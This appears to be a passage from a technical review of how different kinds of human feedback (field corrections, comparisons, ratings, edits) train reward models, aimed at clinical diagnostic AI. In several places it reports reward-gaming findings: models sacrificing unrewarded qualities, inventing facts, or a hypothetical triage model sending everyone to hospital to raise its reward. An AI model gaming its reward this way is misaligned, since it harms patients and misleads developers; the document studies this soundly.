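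Dasgupta and Tosh (2018), in *Structural query-by-committee*, extended the analysis to experts who make mistakes and who can confirm right components as well as correct wrong ones. When an answer conflicts with a hypothesis, their learner lowers the hypothesis's probability instead of discarding it. They prove that the learner's belief converges on the right hypothesis under two assumptions about the expert. One is that when an output contains an error, she comments on a wrong component with at least some minimum probability. If she never comments on a particular component, the learner may never find its right value. They call this situation pathological, but it may be common in a clinic, for instance when nobody reads the follow-up field.

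They also assume that experts are more likely to give the right answer than any single wrong one. Even very unreliable experts can meet this condition. With 11 possible answers, for example, an expert could give the right one 10% of the time and each wrong one 9% of the time. But the condition fails if experts consistently favour one wrong answer, which a draft on the screen can lead them to do. If most clinicians wrongly confirm "clinic visit within a week" because the model has already written it, more feedback of the same kind will make the learner more confident in the error.

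A learner can also treat untouched fields as unknown and fill them in during training. *Structured Learning from Partial Annotations* (Lou and Hamprecht, 2012) applied this approach to software that tracks dividing cells across a series of images. The training method finds the highest-scoring output that agrees with the partial labels and pushes its score above that of the best output that conflicts with them. With 25% of the labels, the model performed about as well as one trained on all of them. This approach avoids treating unchecked fields as confirmed, but it loses the information in fields that the clinician checked and left unchanged.

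The timing of corrections may recover some of that information. In robotics, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) derives preferences from both the correction and what the robot did just before a person stepped in. A clinician who reads from top to bottom and changes the fourth field has probably seen the first three. A "checked and correct" button would record this directly, but it would require another click per field.

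### Part of many outputs or all of a few

If clinicians can label only some fields, a developer can spread the labels over many patients or complete a few outputs. Ning, He and colleagues (2019), in *Partial Or Complete, That Is The Question*, studied this choice for a fixed number of labels. They measure what k labels on one structure are worth by counting the complete answers that remain possible:

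I(k) = log₂(number of valid answers) − average of log₂(number still valid after k labels).

If the parts of a structure are independent, every label adds the same amount of information, so it makes no difference how the developer spreads the labels across structures. If the parts constrain each other, later labels on the same structure add less.

Suppose a simplified output has two fields, diagnosis and next test, each with eight possible values. Each diagnosis fits only two tests and each test fits only two diagnoses, so there are 16 valid combinations and a complete answer provides log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The clinician's first label, on either field, leaves two possible combinations, so it provides 3 bits and the second label provides 1. Labeling one field for each of two patients therefore provides 6 bits, compared with 4 for labeling both fields for one patient.

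Ning and colleagues tested the idea on three language tasks:

| Task | What the parts are | How the parts constrain each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering events in a text | The time relation between each pair of events | If A is before B and B is before C, A is before C |
| Semantic role classification | The role of each phrase, such as who did something to whom | No role can appear twice for the same verb |
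| Shallow parsing | The label that puts each word inside or outside a phrase | Some labels can't follow others |

They started with a small set of complete examples and a larger unlabelled set. In one scheme, they labelled each structure completely before moving to the next, and in the other they labelled random parts of every structure. In both, the model filled in the missing labels, subject to the constraints. They varied the budget from 10% to 100% of the available labels and averaged the results over 50 random repeats.

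Partial labelling gave better results on all three tasks until the budget was large enough to label everything, at which point the difference was negligible. The gains were statistically significant but small. They were largest for ordering events, which has the tightest constraints, and smallest for shallow parsing, which has the loosest. They also shrank at very low budgets, because the model filled in the missing labels badly.

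The researchers simulated both schemes by removing labels from finished datasets, and they assumed that every label is correct and takes the same effort. They acknowledge that an annotator may have to understand the whole structure before labelling any part of it. A clinician has to read the case first. In the two-field example, completing the output is better if the second label takes less than a third of the effort of reading a new case and labelling one field. The experiment compares two ways of collecting field labels, so it provides no evidence that either is better than holistic preferences.

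### A proof in favour of comparisons

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that favours comparisons. In its setup, a teacher who knows the true reward chooses feedback to convey it to a learner. The learner moves through a simulated environment, and the reward for a path is a weighted sum of known features, such as how often the path crosses lava. The learner has to find the weights.

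Every piece of feedback implies that one path is at least as good as another, which rules out some weights. Ambiguity is the volume of the remaining region of weights. The four formats differ in which pairs of paths they can rank.

| Format | Pairs of paths it can rank |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Any two paths |
| Demonstration | The best path and any other from the same starting point |
| Correction | The learner's path and an improved one from the same starting point |
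| Emergency stop | Stopping at some point on a path and carrying on along it |

According to three propositions, unlimited comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the weights than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. Every correction ranks two paths, so a teacher with unlimited comparisons can reproduce all the information in the corrections. Comparisons can also rank paths from different starting points, which corrections never do, and at least one of those extra rankings rules out weights that the corrections allowed.

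The order changes when budgets are small. In a grid world with two features and budgets of 1 to 20 random queries, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations are efficient because each one ranks the best path above many alternatives at once. In a second simulation, where lava was by far the most important feature, emergency stops did better than random comparisons. Few random pairs differed in their contact with lava, so most comparisons were uninformative. Dangerous errors in medicine pose the same problem. If 2% of outputs have the wrong urgency, only about 4% of random pairs differ on whether the urgency is right.

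These differences largely disappeared when the teacher selected informative environments and queries. Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations then all taught rewards that produced the best possible behaviour in the 50 lava layouts. Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave weights undetermined if the environment never varies the relevant features. For diagnosis, that favours a varied set of patients over many judgments on similar ones.

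### The same patient and fallible judges

A starting point in this proof corresponds to a patient's case. Comparisons have a strict advantage over corrections only if there are at least two starting points and a comparison across them that the corrections don't already imply. Clinicians normally compare two outputs for the same patient. Every such comparison is also a possible correction, because the teacher in the proof can replace a path with any better one. If all comparisons are of this kind, the two formats leave the same ambiguity, and the proposition gives no reason to prefer comparisons.

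Clinicians' field corrections are narrower than that. A clinician wouldn't correct output B into output A, because that would mean fixing the urgency but moving the pneumonia to the wrong lung. Her edit pairs show only that each weight is positive. With six weights that could each be positive or negative, this leaves 1/64 of the original region. Comparisons between outputs with one error each can rank the six weights by importance, which leaves 1/46,080. Comparisons therefore reduce ambiguity more for a single patient, but for a reason that the proof doesn't use. A complete ranking takes about ten comparisons if the clinician never makes a mistake and the developer can choose the pairs.

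Asking clinicians to compare outputs for different patients would restore the original advantage, but it would add error because one case may be harder or the clinician may be more lenient about it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse such case-specific shifts in numerical ratings. Subtracting the ratings of two answers to the same prompt cancels the shift. For rewards that are weighted sums, neither raw ratings nor differences are always better, because subtraction removes bias but can make the estimates less stable. Developers can subtract ratings after clinicians have entered them, so cancelling the shift doesn't require holistic preferences.

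Mistakes by judges are a more serious problem for the proof. Larian and colleagues assume that every answer is right and leave noisy feedback to later work. In their scheme, a single wrong click can exclude the true weights permanently. Other methods tolerate errors by asking for more feedback. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017), in *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, consider a user who either accepts a proposed model or points out a specific mistake, and who is right with probability p. With N possible models, their learner needs at most log₂ N rounds if the user is always right, and about

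log₂ N / (1 − H(p))

rounds otherwise, provided that each right answer lies on a shortest route to the target. A user who is right 90% of the time roughly doubles the number of rounds.

The same error rate also lowers the bit counts. If clinicians pick the worse output 10% of the time, a comparison gives at most 0.53 bits instead of 1. If they mismark 10% of fields, six right/wrong marks give 1.27 bits instead of 2.81. This loss is proportionally larger because only 10% of the fields are wrong, so half of all "wrong" marks would be false alarms. The six marks still give more information than a comparison, but by a smaller margin than the original count suggested.

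Assuming a fixed error rate overstates how much the learner gains from comparisons between close outputs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two outputs differ by half a point in score, clinicians pick the better one 62% of the time, and each choice gives only 0.04 bits of information about which is better. It would take about 24 such choices to match one faultless answer. Ordering two fields of similar importance requires these close comparisons, but getting that order wrong does little harm. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) derives an accuracy bound showing that a learned reward ranks pairs more reliably when their true scores are further apart and when the compared pairs connect the outputs well to one another.

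Larian and colleagues' learner already has the features of every path, which is the biggest difference from diagnosis. A diagnostic reward model has to learn whether "right lower lobe" is correct for a given X-ray before any weight on location can help. In the proof, a correction counts only as a ranking of two paths, but a clinician's correction also supplies the correct value.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) learn from edits in three ways. They train on the edited text, on the pair of original and edited texts, and to reduce the amount of editing. In their theoretical analysis, none of the three is best for every user, dataset and model. On two test domains, combining the three outperformed using any one alone.

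## Experiments outside medicine that compare the formats

Several research groups have trained models on different kinds of feedback and compared the results. They worked with toxic text, factual questions, generated images, simulated robots and writing assistants, and they reached conflicting conclusions. These tasks are too unlike diagnosis to show how large the difference between formats would be there, but the reasons one format worked better than another often still apply.

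### The same verdict, delivered sentence by sentence

Wu and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 that tests credit assignment almost in isolation. They trained GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019 with under a billion parameters, to continue prompts from the web without writing anything toxic. The reward came from Perspective, an automatic detector that scores the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after every sentence:

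reward = toxicity of the text before the sentence − toxicity of the text including it.

If the second sentence raises the toxicity from 0.1 to 0.6 and the third leaves it there, the second earns −0.5 and the third earns 0. The intermediate scores cancel when these rewards are summed, so the total differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. Both versions therefore got the same overall feedback, but only the sentence-level version got feedback on which sentences raised the toxicity.

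Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each test prompt and recorded the most toxic one. Its toxicity averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on the whole-text reward and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. The sentence-level model also reached low toxicity in fewer training steps and wrote more fluently than the whole-text model. The perplexity of its text, which measures how poorly another language model predicts it, was 9.8, compared with 11.8 for the whole-text model and 9.6 before training.

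The continuations were at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The detector that supplied the rewards also did the final scoring, so some of the improvement may reflect its blind spots, but this problem affects both versions equally. The experiment is good evidence that locating an error helps training even when the location adds nothing to the overall verdict. It provides little evidence about human feedback, because no person marked the text.

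### Marked errors against overall preferences

Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people did the marking. The model had to answer each ambiguous factual question in a short paragraph, using passages from Wikipedia. The researchers started with T5-large, which is about the same size and age as GPT-2 large, and first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then gave feedback on its answers to about 2,800 further questions.

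For the detailed format, a worker read one answer and marked any part that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, any part that was false or unsupported by the passages, and any missing information. For the overall format, workers from the same group read four answers to a question and gave a preference for each of the six pairs, with ties allowed. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, so the comparison holds the workers' time nearly equal. The workers also wrote a corrected version of each answer, but the predictors of relevance and factual accuracy learned only from the marks, so the experiment tests the equivalent of field ratings on diagnostic outputs rather than field corrections.

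The same workers then judged the trained models' answers to 200 new questions.

| What the workers compared | Detailed feedback better | Tie | Preferences better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71% | 9.5% |
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45% | 24.5% |

These percentages amount to 61 wins and 49 losses on overall quality, a gap that chance would produce more than a quarter of the time. The result is still notable because the preference-trained model had learned from this kind of judgment and could have been expected to win. The count on completeness is 39 to 19, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. The workers also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant material in the answers of the model trained on detailed feedback. Preference training had also reduced factual errors, but it had increased irrelevance and repetition.

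Automatic scores on the full test set of 948 questions show the same order.

| Model | Sentence parts without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score | Overlap with human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 | 49.0 |
| Trained on preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 | 49.8 |
| Trained on detailed feedback | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 49.9 |

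The scores in the first three columns come from the same predictors that supplied the rewards for detailed feedback, which gives the model trained on that feedback an advantage. The last column uses ROUGE, a standard measure of shared wording that neither model trained on, and the two models are level on it.

Much of the difference may come from how accurate the reward models were. The preference reward model agreed with the workers on only 57.2% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so it gave the language model in the preference arm unreliable feedback. The completeness predictor, which also ranks pairs, reached 70.9%. The other two classify parts of an answer as right or wrong, so their accuracies of 69.6% for relevance and 77.8% for facts are not strictly comparable with the ranking accuracies. A few thousand questions were enough to train useful error detectors but not a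 useful predictor of overall quality, and the experiment does not show whether far more preference data would have closed the gap.

Workers also agreed with each other more often about errors than about preferences. When two workers independently marked each of 300 answers, they seldom chose exactly the same words, but they agreed on 83% of sentence parts for relevance, 92% of sentences for facts and 85% of answers for completeness. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on completeness 62.5% of the time. A structured diagnostic output avoids disagreement about where an error begins and ends, because its fields have fixed boundaries.

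The model's age also affects how much information each mark provides. In the relevance predictor's training data, 48% of sentence parts contained an error, so each mark provided almost one bit. Marks on a modern diagnostic model that rarely makes errors would provide much less.

### Rewards that pull against each other

Separate rewards can conflict, which a single preference score hides. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on all three rewards, the factual accuracy reward rose steadily. The relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and later recovered. Adding background makes an answer more complete but may make it less relevant, so the model could not maximise both.

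The researchers then removed one reward at a time. Without the relevance reward, the average answer length rose from 102 to 179 because the model copied long stretches of the passages, and the share of relevant sentence parts fell from 52% to 25%. Without the factual reward, answers became short and direct but were often made up, and the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 83% to 64%. Without the completeness reward, the model wrote concise, accurate answers that left out useful information.

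A model can therefore sacrifice a quality that the reward leaves out to gain on those it includes. Diagnostic fields create similar conflicts. If developers reward a model for never missing an urgent patient but don't penalise needless admissions, the model can most easily raise its reward by sending everyone to hospital.

### When overall scores beat attributes

In 2024, Collins and colleagues tested whether detailed feedback would also help a reward model for generated images. In their main experiment, it made the model's predictions worse. They used about 5,000 images that two generators had produced from text prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a purpose, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide. The researchers averaged the nine ratings and used the result to label each image good or bad.

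They compared two designs. The simple design predicted the overall label directly from the image and the prompt. The two-stage design first predicted up to twelve attributes, then combined them in a weighted sum fitted to the same overall labels. Eight attributes described the image, such as whether it was distorted, photorealistic or captivating, and four described how well its objects, actions, properties and relations matched the prompt. On held-out images, the simple design separated good images from bad ones more accurately. It also cost less for a given accuracy, assuming that each attribute label costs as much as an overall label.

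The two-stage model had all the simple model's overall labels plus the attribute labels, so a lack of data can't explain why it did worse. Its structure can explain the result, because the second stage receives only the attributes. Anything about an image that they fail to describe is lost before the final score, whereas the simple model can use any pattern that helps. Using both groups of attributes worked better than using image quality alone, which suggests that the list was still missing things people cared about.

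Machines supplied the attribute labels. One AI model answered questions such as whether an image was captivating, and another system checked the image against the prompt. Collins and colleagues suggest that the result may be due to a mismatch between these labels and human opinion, the averaging over different purposes, the simplicity of the two-stage model, or attributes that have no value for this task. The experiment shows that a reward model built on a dozen machine-labelled attributes can perform worse than one built on human scores. It is still unknown whether human attribute labels would have done better.

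A follow-up with new images also weakens the case for overall scores. The researchers scored the images with both reward models and chose 194 pairs on which the models strongly disagreed. Three people then judged each pair. They preferred the image the simple model scored higher in 25.6% of votes and the one the two-stage model scored higher in 24.9%, and they were unsure in the other 49.5%. Although the simple model was better at predicting ratings, it was no better at picking images. When people had to say which image had more of a single attribute, they were unsure in 31% of votes about distortion and in 99% of votes about how funny the images were, which makes humour a poor candidate for feedback.

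Collins and colleagues replaced the human scores with an artificial rule to test whether detailed feedback could help at all. The rule checked in turn whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling, and chaotic, then labeled it good or bad. A two-stage model trained on those three attributes now beat a simple model trained on the labels. Adding the remaining image attributes made little difference, but leaving out the three relevant ones sharply reduced accuracy.

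This experiment was the best possible case for detailed feedback because the same AI labels trained the model and defined the right answer. A diagnostic output comes close to this case when an expert panel has determined the right value of each field and the fields cover everything that matters.

### Six formats computed from a known reward

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used ten standard simulated test environments, including bodies that learn to walk or swim, a robot arm and cars on a motorway. Each environment has a true reward that the researchers can read, which removes the doubt about what people really want. The researchers used this reward, and expert models already trained on it, to generate six kinds of feedback with 10,000 items of each.

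| Feedback | What the simulated teacher provides | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for up to 50 steps of behaviour | To predict the score |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches of behaviour | To rank the pair |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behaviour | To rank it above random behaviour |
| Correction | What an expert would have done from the same starting point | To rank it above the original |
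| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | To predict the reward |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | To rank the pair |

The names differ from those of their closest medical equivalents. A correction here replaces the entire stretch of behaviour, so it is closer to a full rewrite than to a field correction. A description is closest to detailed feedback with weights attached, because it gives a feature's value wherever it occurs. A clinician would be giving a description if she could say how many points a model should lose for missing the urgency in patients with low oxygen.

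The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then used that model's scores to train a new agent (the model that controls the body or car). Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents. Demonstrations worked best for the simulated swimmer, and comparisons, the usual choice in the field, had no general advantage. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the experts. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged body, agents did much worse than they would have with the true reward.

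Each format had the same number of items, but the amount of information per item differed. A comparison carries at most 1 bit and a rating on a ten-point scale at most 3.3 bits. A description is a number taken directly from the true reward, and it applies to a single kind of moment instead of 50 steps at once. Its success shows that it helps to know exactly what each feature is worth, but no clinician has such numbers, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real descriptions would be difficult to collect.

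They also added errors by perturbing the true reward before computing the feedback. As the errors grew, the learned rewards generally tracked the true reward less well. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons worsened most, and those learned from descriptions were the most stable. Agents were less affected than the reward models, and moderate errors sometimes improved the agents' performance, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. Their way of adding errors mostly reverses comparisons between options of similar quality, so it may understate human mistakes such as misclicks, which can reverse an obvious choice.

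In the six environments with walking or swimming bodies, reward models trained on corrections or demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those trained on other types of feedback. Metz and colleagues say this happened because the corrections and demonstrations came from an expert model's behaviour instead of from the reward itself. A reward model can rank every pair built from such feedback correctly just by learning to recognise how the expert moves. Medical developers run the same risk when they use a polished reference answer as the preferred output.

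How closely a learned reward matched the true reward did not always predict how well the agent performed. Simulated humanoid agents came close to expert performance on learned rewards that tracked the true reward badly, while four-legged agents did poorly on rewards that tracked it well. The image experiment mainly measured how well a reward model predicted held-out scores, which is a weak guide to the behaviour of a model trained on that reward. A diagnostic project would therefore have to test the diagnostic model itself.

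Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards from all six types of feedback. For one running body, the average did as well as the best single type. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than a typical single type and sometimes worse, and giving more weight to the more confident reward models did not fix this. Smaller trials with the running body suggest that adding a type helps only if its feedback is sound. Every pair of types that left out corrections did better than either type alone, while mixtures that included corrections, the weakest type in those trials, did worse.

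### One edit as a demonstration, a preference or a cost

A correction to a language model's draft can be used for training in more ways than a correction to a simulated robot. Suppose a clinician changes "clinic visit within a week" in output B to "hospital assessment today". Misra and colleagues could treat that edit as a demonstration to imitate, as an edit pair for DPO, or as a penalty equal to the number of changed words. A second model learns to predict this penalty, and the language model then learns to write drafts that need few changes.

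Their theory compares the three under the assumption that a user is more likely to change a worse answer into a better one than the reverse, in proportion to how probable an ideal model would make each answer. The user need not reach the ideal answer in one edit. Under this assumption, edit pairs follow the Bradley-Terry formula, which justifies using DPO on them even though a person wrote one of the two answers.

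Demonstrations work well only if users finish the job. Let γ be the smallest chance that an edit turns a draft into the ideal answer, and let D be the distance between the starting model and the ideal one. Imitation can leave an error of up to roughly

(1 − γ) × D,

however many edits the developer collects. If users reach the ideal answer at least 80% of the time, no more than about a fifth of the original distance remains in this term. If they do so only 10% of the time, up to nine-tenths may remain. The error comes from whatever users leave uncorrected, which the model learns to copy.

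Preferences have no such floor, because a half-corrected output is still better than the draft. Their weakness is coverage, since the guarantee requires more edits as the trained model's outputs differ more from the drafts that users edited. Learning from cost depends on how complicated the cost is to predict and how often the starting model writes something close to the ideal answer. In all three cases, halving the remaining avoidable error takes about four times as many edits.

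In diagnosis, a count of changed words would also not measure harm, since changing "left" to "right" or "routine" to "urgent" counts as one changed word.

### Which mixture worked

Misra and colleagues tested the theory on writing tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). In these tasks, a model summarises documents or drafts emails for a user and sees the user's edits but not the preferences behind them. The user might want bullet points for an encyclopaedia article and a question-and-answer format for a film review. GPT-4 played the user. The researchers had GPT-4 check first whether a draft already met the user's preferences, because when they asked it straight away for an edit, it changed satisfactory drafts too.

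Gao and colleagues had a language model infer from each edit what the user wanted, then stored that description and added it to the instructions for similar documents. This reduced editing more than the alternatives they tried, without retraining the model. A diagnostic system could similarly infer the reason for a clinician's correction, or ask the clinician to state it.

Misra and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Another language model played two kinds of user. The thorough user edited each draft to satisfy every hidden preference, while the partial user satisfied only some of them each time. At test time, the thorough user edited 200 new drafts. The researchers left out learning from cost, which is hard to implement, and combined learning from preferences and learning from demonstrations in two ways. The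 joint method trains one model on the sum of the two losses. The switching method keeps the separately trained models and chooses one for each new draft, favouring models whose drafts have needed little editing and models it has seldom tried.

The table gives the average number of edits per word of the draft, so lower is better. The column headings name the task and the user whose edits provided the training data.

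| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Joint | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training on demonstrations worked as the theory predicts. It nearly halved the editing that summaries needed when the training edits were thorough, but barely reduced it when they were partial. Training on preferences worked as well with partial edits as with thorough ones on emails, but on summaries with thorough edits it made the model worse than no training. Models trained with DPO also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers trimmed repetitive endings from every method's drafts.

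The joint method clearly performed best on summaries, while preferences alone were at least as good as either mixture on emails. Switching never came first, but it avoided the worst failures. Its largest shortfall against the best method averaged 0.159, practically the same as the joint method's 0.161. When a different language model simulated the user at test time, the joint method came first in three of the four settings and preferences came first in the fourth.

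No single method was reliable in every setting, so developers who collect edits have good reason to try demonstrations and preferences together. The evidence for any particular combination is weaker, because each figure averages three runs and the users were language models whose hidden preferences concerned tone and layout. A clinician editing a medical note may be correcting a fact, adjusting the style or both, and a simulated user with fixed preferences doesn't reproduce that mix of reasons.

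### Why the findings clash

The text and image experiments disagree less when both use the same measure. Wu and colleagues found that detailed feedback on text brought the clearest gains on the qualities that workers had marked. Collins and colleagues judged their image reward models mainly on overall scores, where detailed feedback did worse. But when people in either study chose between final outputs, neither format had a clear lead. Detailed feedback received 30.5% of the votes for text answers and holistic feedback 24.5%, while for images the shares were 24.9% and 25.6%. A diagnostic project that counts wrong urgency ratings may therefore favour field-level feedback, while one that counts how often clinicians like the output may find no difference, even if both train the same models.

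The experiments also differ in how complete their lists are. Workers in the text experiment gave their preferences after looking for errors, and the three error types covered most of what can be wrong with a factual answer. Image raters could like or dislike a picture for any reason, so the researchers had to guess which attributes mattered. The artificial rule removed that guesswork, which reversed the image result. Diagnostic fields probably fall between these cases, since they name the main clinical decisions but omit matters such as the patient's circumstances.

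| Experiment | Source of the detailed labels | Measure of success | Format that did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | Crowd workers | Marked errors and workers' choices | Detailed on errors, no clear winner overall |
| Images, human ratings | AI models | Predicted overall ratings | Overall scores |
| Images, artificial rule | AI models, which also defined the target | Predicted verdicts of the rule | Detailed, with the right attributes |
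| Simulated bodies and cars | Calculation from the true reward | Agent's true reward | Usually descriptions |
| Summaries and emails | Language models acting as users | Edits still needed | Joint training on summaries, preferences on emails |

Only the experiment on factual answers used detailed labels from people. The simulated teachers never skipped a field out of fatigue or accepted a wrong value because it was already in the draft, so their results show how well a format could work if people used it as intended. The image study, by contrast, may have put the detailed format at a disadvantage, because it used overall scores from people but attribute labels from a machine.

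The experiments also used different kinds of corrections. With simulated bodies, an expert replaced the whole stretch of behaviour, and these corrections were among the least reliable signals. Edits to summaries and emails were useful, and developers could also train the language model to imitate the edited text. A field correction changes even less of the output than those edits did, so a reward model has little chance to learn an expert's style instead of the clinical point. That advantage disappears if developers let clinicians rewrite the whole output and label the result a correction.

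## Training experiments on medical models

Most medical experiments on this question share one design. Researchers start with pairs of answers in which one has been judged better than the other. They train one model on that verdict alone, and another on the verdict plus the places where the two answers differ. The second model usually does better, by a few points. But clinicians supplied few of the verdicts, which limits what the results show about their feedback.

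### Edits that doctors made at work

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), used real corrections from an app that records consultations and drafts clinical notes. Doctors and scribes fixed the drafts for their own records, without instructions on how to make the edits useful for research. The data covered 215 consultations by 10 physicians. The researchers trained on 70 of the notes, split into 1,279 short passages, each with a draft and its edited version.

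Their method, SALT, lines up the two versions and trains on each word according to whether the user deleted, kept or added it. Suppose a draft reads "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the user changes it to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". Training lowers the probability of the deleted words, "takes", "one" and "daily". It raises the probability of "patient" and "aspirin", which the user kept, and of the words that the user added. If p is the probability the model gives to a word, the loss is −log(1 − p) for a deleted word and −log p for a kept or added one. DPO does not distinguish between changed and unchanged words.

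That distinction matters because real edits are small. About 6% of the words in the edited notes differed from the draft, compared with 46% in reference notes that people had written from scratch.

Yao and colleagues compared the methods on the same edits, using a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

| Training method | Word overlap with the edited notes (ROUGE-1) | Test pairs ranked correctly |
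|---|---|---|
| Imitating the edited notes | 0.381 | 37% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.379 | 48% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.372 | 53% |
| SALT | 0.394 | 59% |

SALT did best on both measures, though its lead in overlap was small. With the higher β, DPO ranked more pairs correctly, but its notes resembled the edited ones less. This problem recurred in later work.

Overlap with an edited note is also a weak test of clinical quality. In trials with another model, T5, the researchers counted how often the trained model repeated material that users had deleted. Training with SALT instead of plain imitation reduced the repetition of deleted words by about 5%, but reduced the repetition of deleted medical concepts by only 1%. The researchers also warn that an edit may reflect a doctor's personal taste rather than a mistake in the draft.

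Privacy rules make edits like these hard to obtain, so *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of clinicians. The two models added false information to good discharge summaries and missing facts to weak ones. On the resulting synthetic pairs, SALT, which tracks individual changes, again did slightly better than DPO. With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), DPO raised a factual accuracy score by 1.35% and SALT raised it by 2.04%. With GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), the gains were 2.93% and 4.64%.

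One doctor and two medical students checked a sample of ten summaries. They classed 43% of the changes GPT-4 proposed to improve a summary as concerning factual accuracy, compared with 29% for GPT-3.5. If this very small sample is typical, most of the synthetic edits did not correct a fact.

### How FIRE-MPO uses an edit

FIRE-MPO, a method from June 2026, combines edit pairs with a reward that falls only on the changed words. Its paper, *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, tests it on models that read medical images. The training pairs come from the model's own answers:

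1. The model answers a question about an image, or writes a chest X-ray report.
2. If the answer contains a clinical error, an editing model replaces the wrong phrase with the right one from the dataset's reference answer. The two versions form an edit pair.
3. If the answer is already right, the editing model inserts a plausible error, and the original becomes the preferred answer.
4. The editing model marks the phrases that differ.

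GPT-4o-mini edited the answers to questions and Gemini 3 Flash Preview edited the reports, changing at most two or three words per sentence. No clinician took part. Clinicians' corrections would supply only the pairs in step 2, because a field that a clinician leaves unchanged has no wrong version to reject.

Each pair also has a second copy with a damaged image. A segmentation program finds the region that the question concerns, such as the right lower lobe, and the researchers add random noise to it. They reverse the preference for this copy, so the model loses reward for giving the correct answer when it can no longer see the evidence. This should discourage lucky guesses, but it teaches the model to favour the wrong phrase over the right one on a damaged image, when ideally it would say that the image is unreadable.

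Let d be the reward for the right phrases minus the reward for the wrong ones on the clear image, and let d′ be the same difference on the damaged image. The main part of the loss is

−log σ(d) − 0.1 × log σ(−d′),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The second term has a tenth of the weight of the first.

The regulariser, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p / q), which measures how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p. The measure gives different results in the two directions. KL(start, new) grows when the new model neglects words that the starting model used, and KL(new, start) grows when the new model favours words that the starting model rarely used. FIRE-MPO adds

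0.01 × sum over words of (½ KL(start, new) + ½ KL(new, start)).

The published formula covers every word in the answer, whereas the accompanying pseudocode covers only the changed phrases.

Suppose the starting model gives "left" a probability of 90% and "right" 10% for the man with pneumonia, and training shifts these to 20% and 80%. With β at 0.1, d rises from 0 to 0.36, and the first term of the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.53. The regulariser adds only about 0.01, so it hardly discourages a correction that the data support, but it can still discourage changes that do not reduce the first term.

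### Reward on style and reward on content

The researchers first looked at which words the trained models had learned to favour. They used an automatic tagger to mark the medical words in real chest X-ray reports, then had models trained with three methods score the same text. For each report, they recorded which model put the most reward on the medical words. The DPO model did so in 14% of correct reports, the MMedPO model in 27% and the FIRE-MPO model in 59%. Like DPO, MMedPO scores whole answers, but it gives more weight to pairs with clinically important errors.

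By chance, each method would come first in 33% of reports, so DPO did worse than chance on medical words. On the other words, DPO came first most often, in 36% of reports. The split was nearly the same for incorrect reports, where the best method is the one that most lowers the reward on the false medical words. These percentages count how often each of the three methods came first, so they don't measure how much of DPO's reward fell on medical content. They also measure what FIRE-MPO's loss directly trains for, so the result checks that the method works as designed rather than providing evidence of better diagnosis.

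A separate test shows the effect of rewarding style. The researchers kept the loss function fixed and changed only how they wrote the preference pairs. The table gives the accuracy of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, on open-ended questions from the SLAKE and VQA-RAD datasets.

| Training pairs | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.49 | 40.53 |
| Reference answer preferred to the model's own answer | 47.77 | 38.94 |
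| Both answers in the short style of the references | 52.36 | 44.21 |
| Both answers in the model's own style (edit pairs) | 55.38 | 39.47 |

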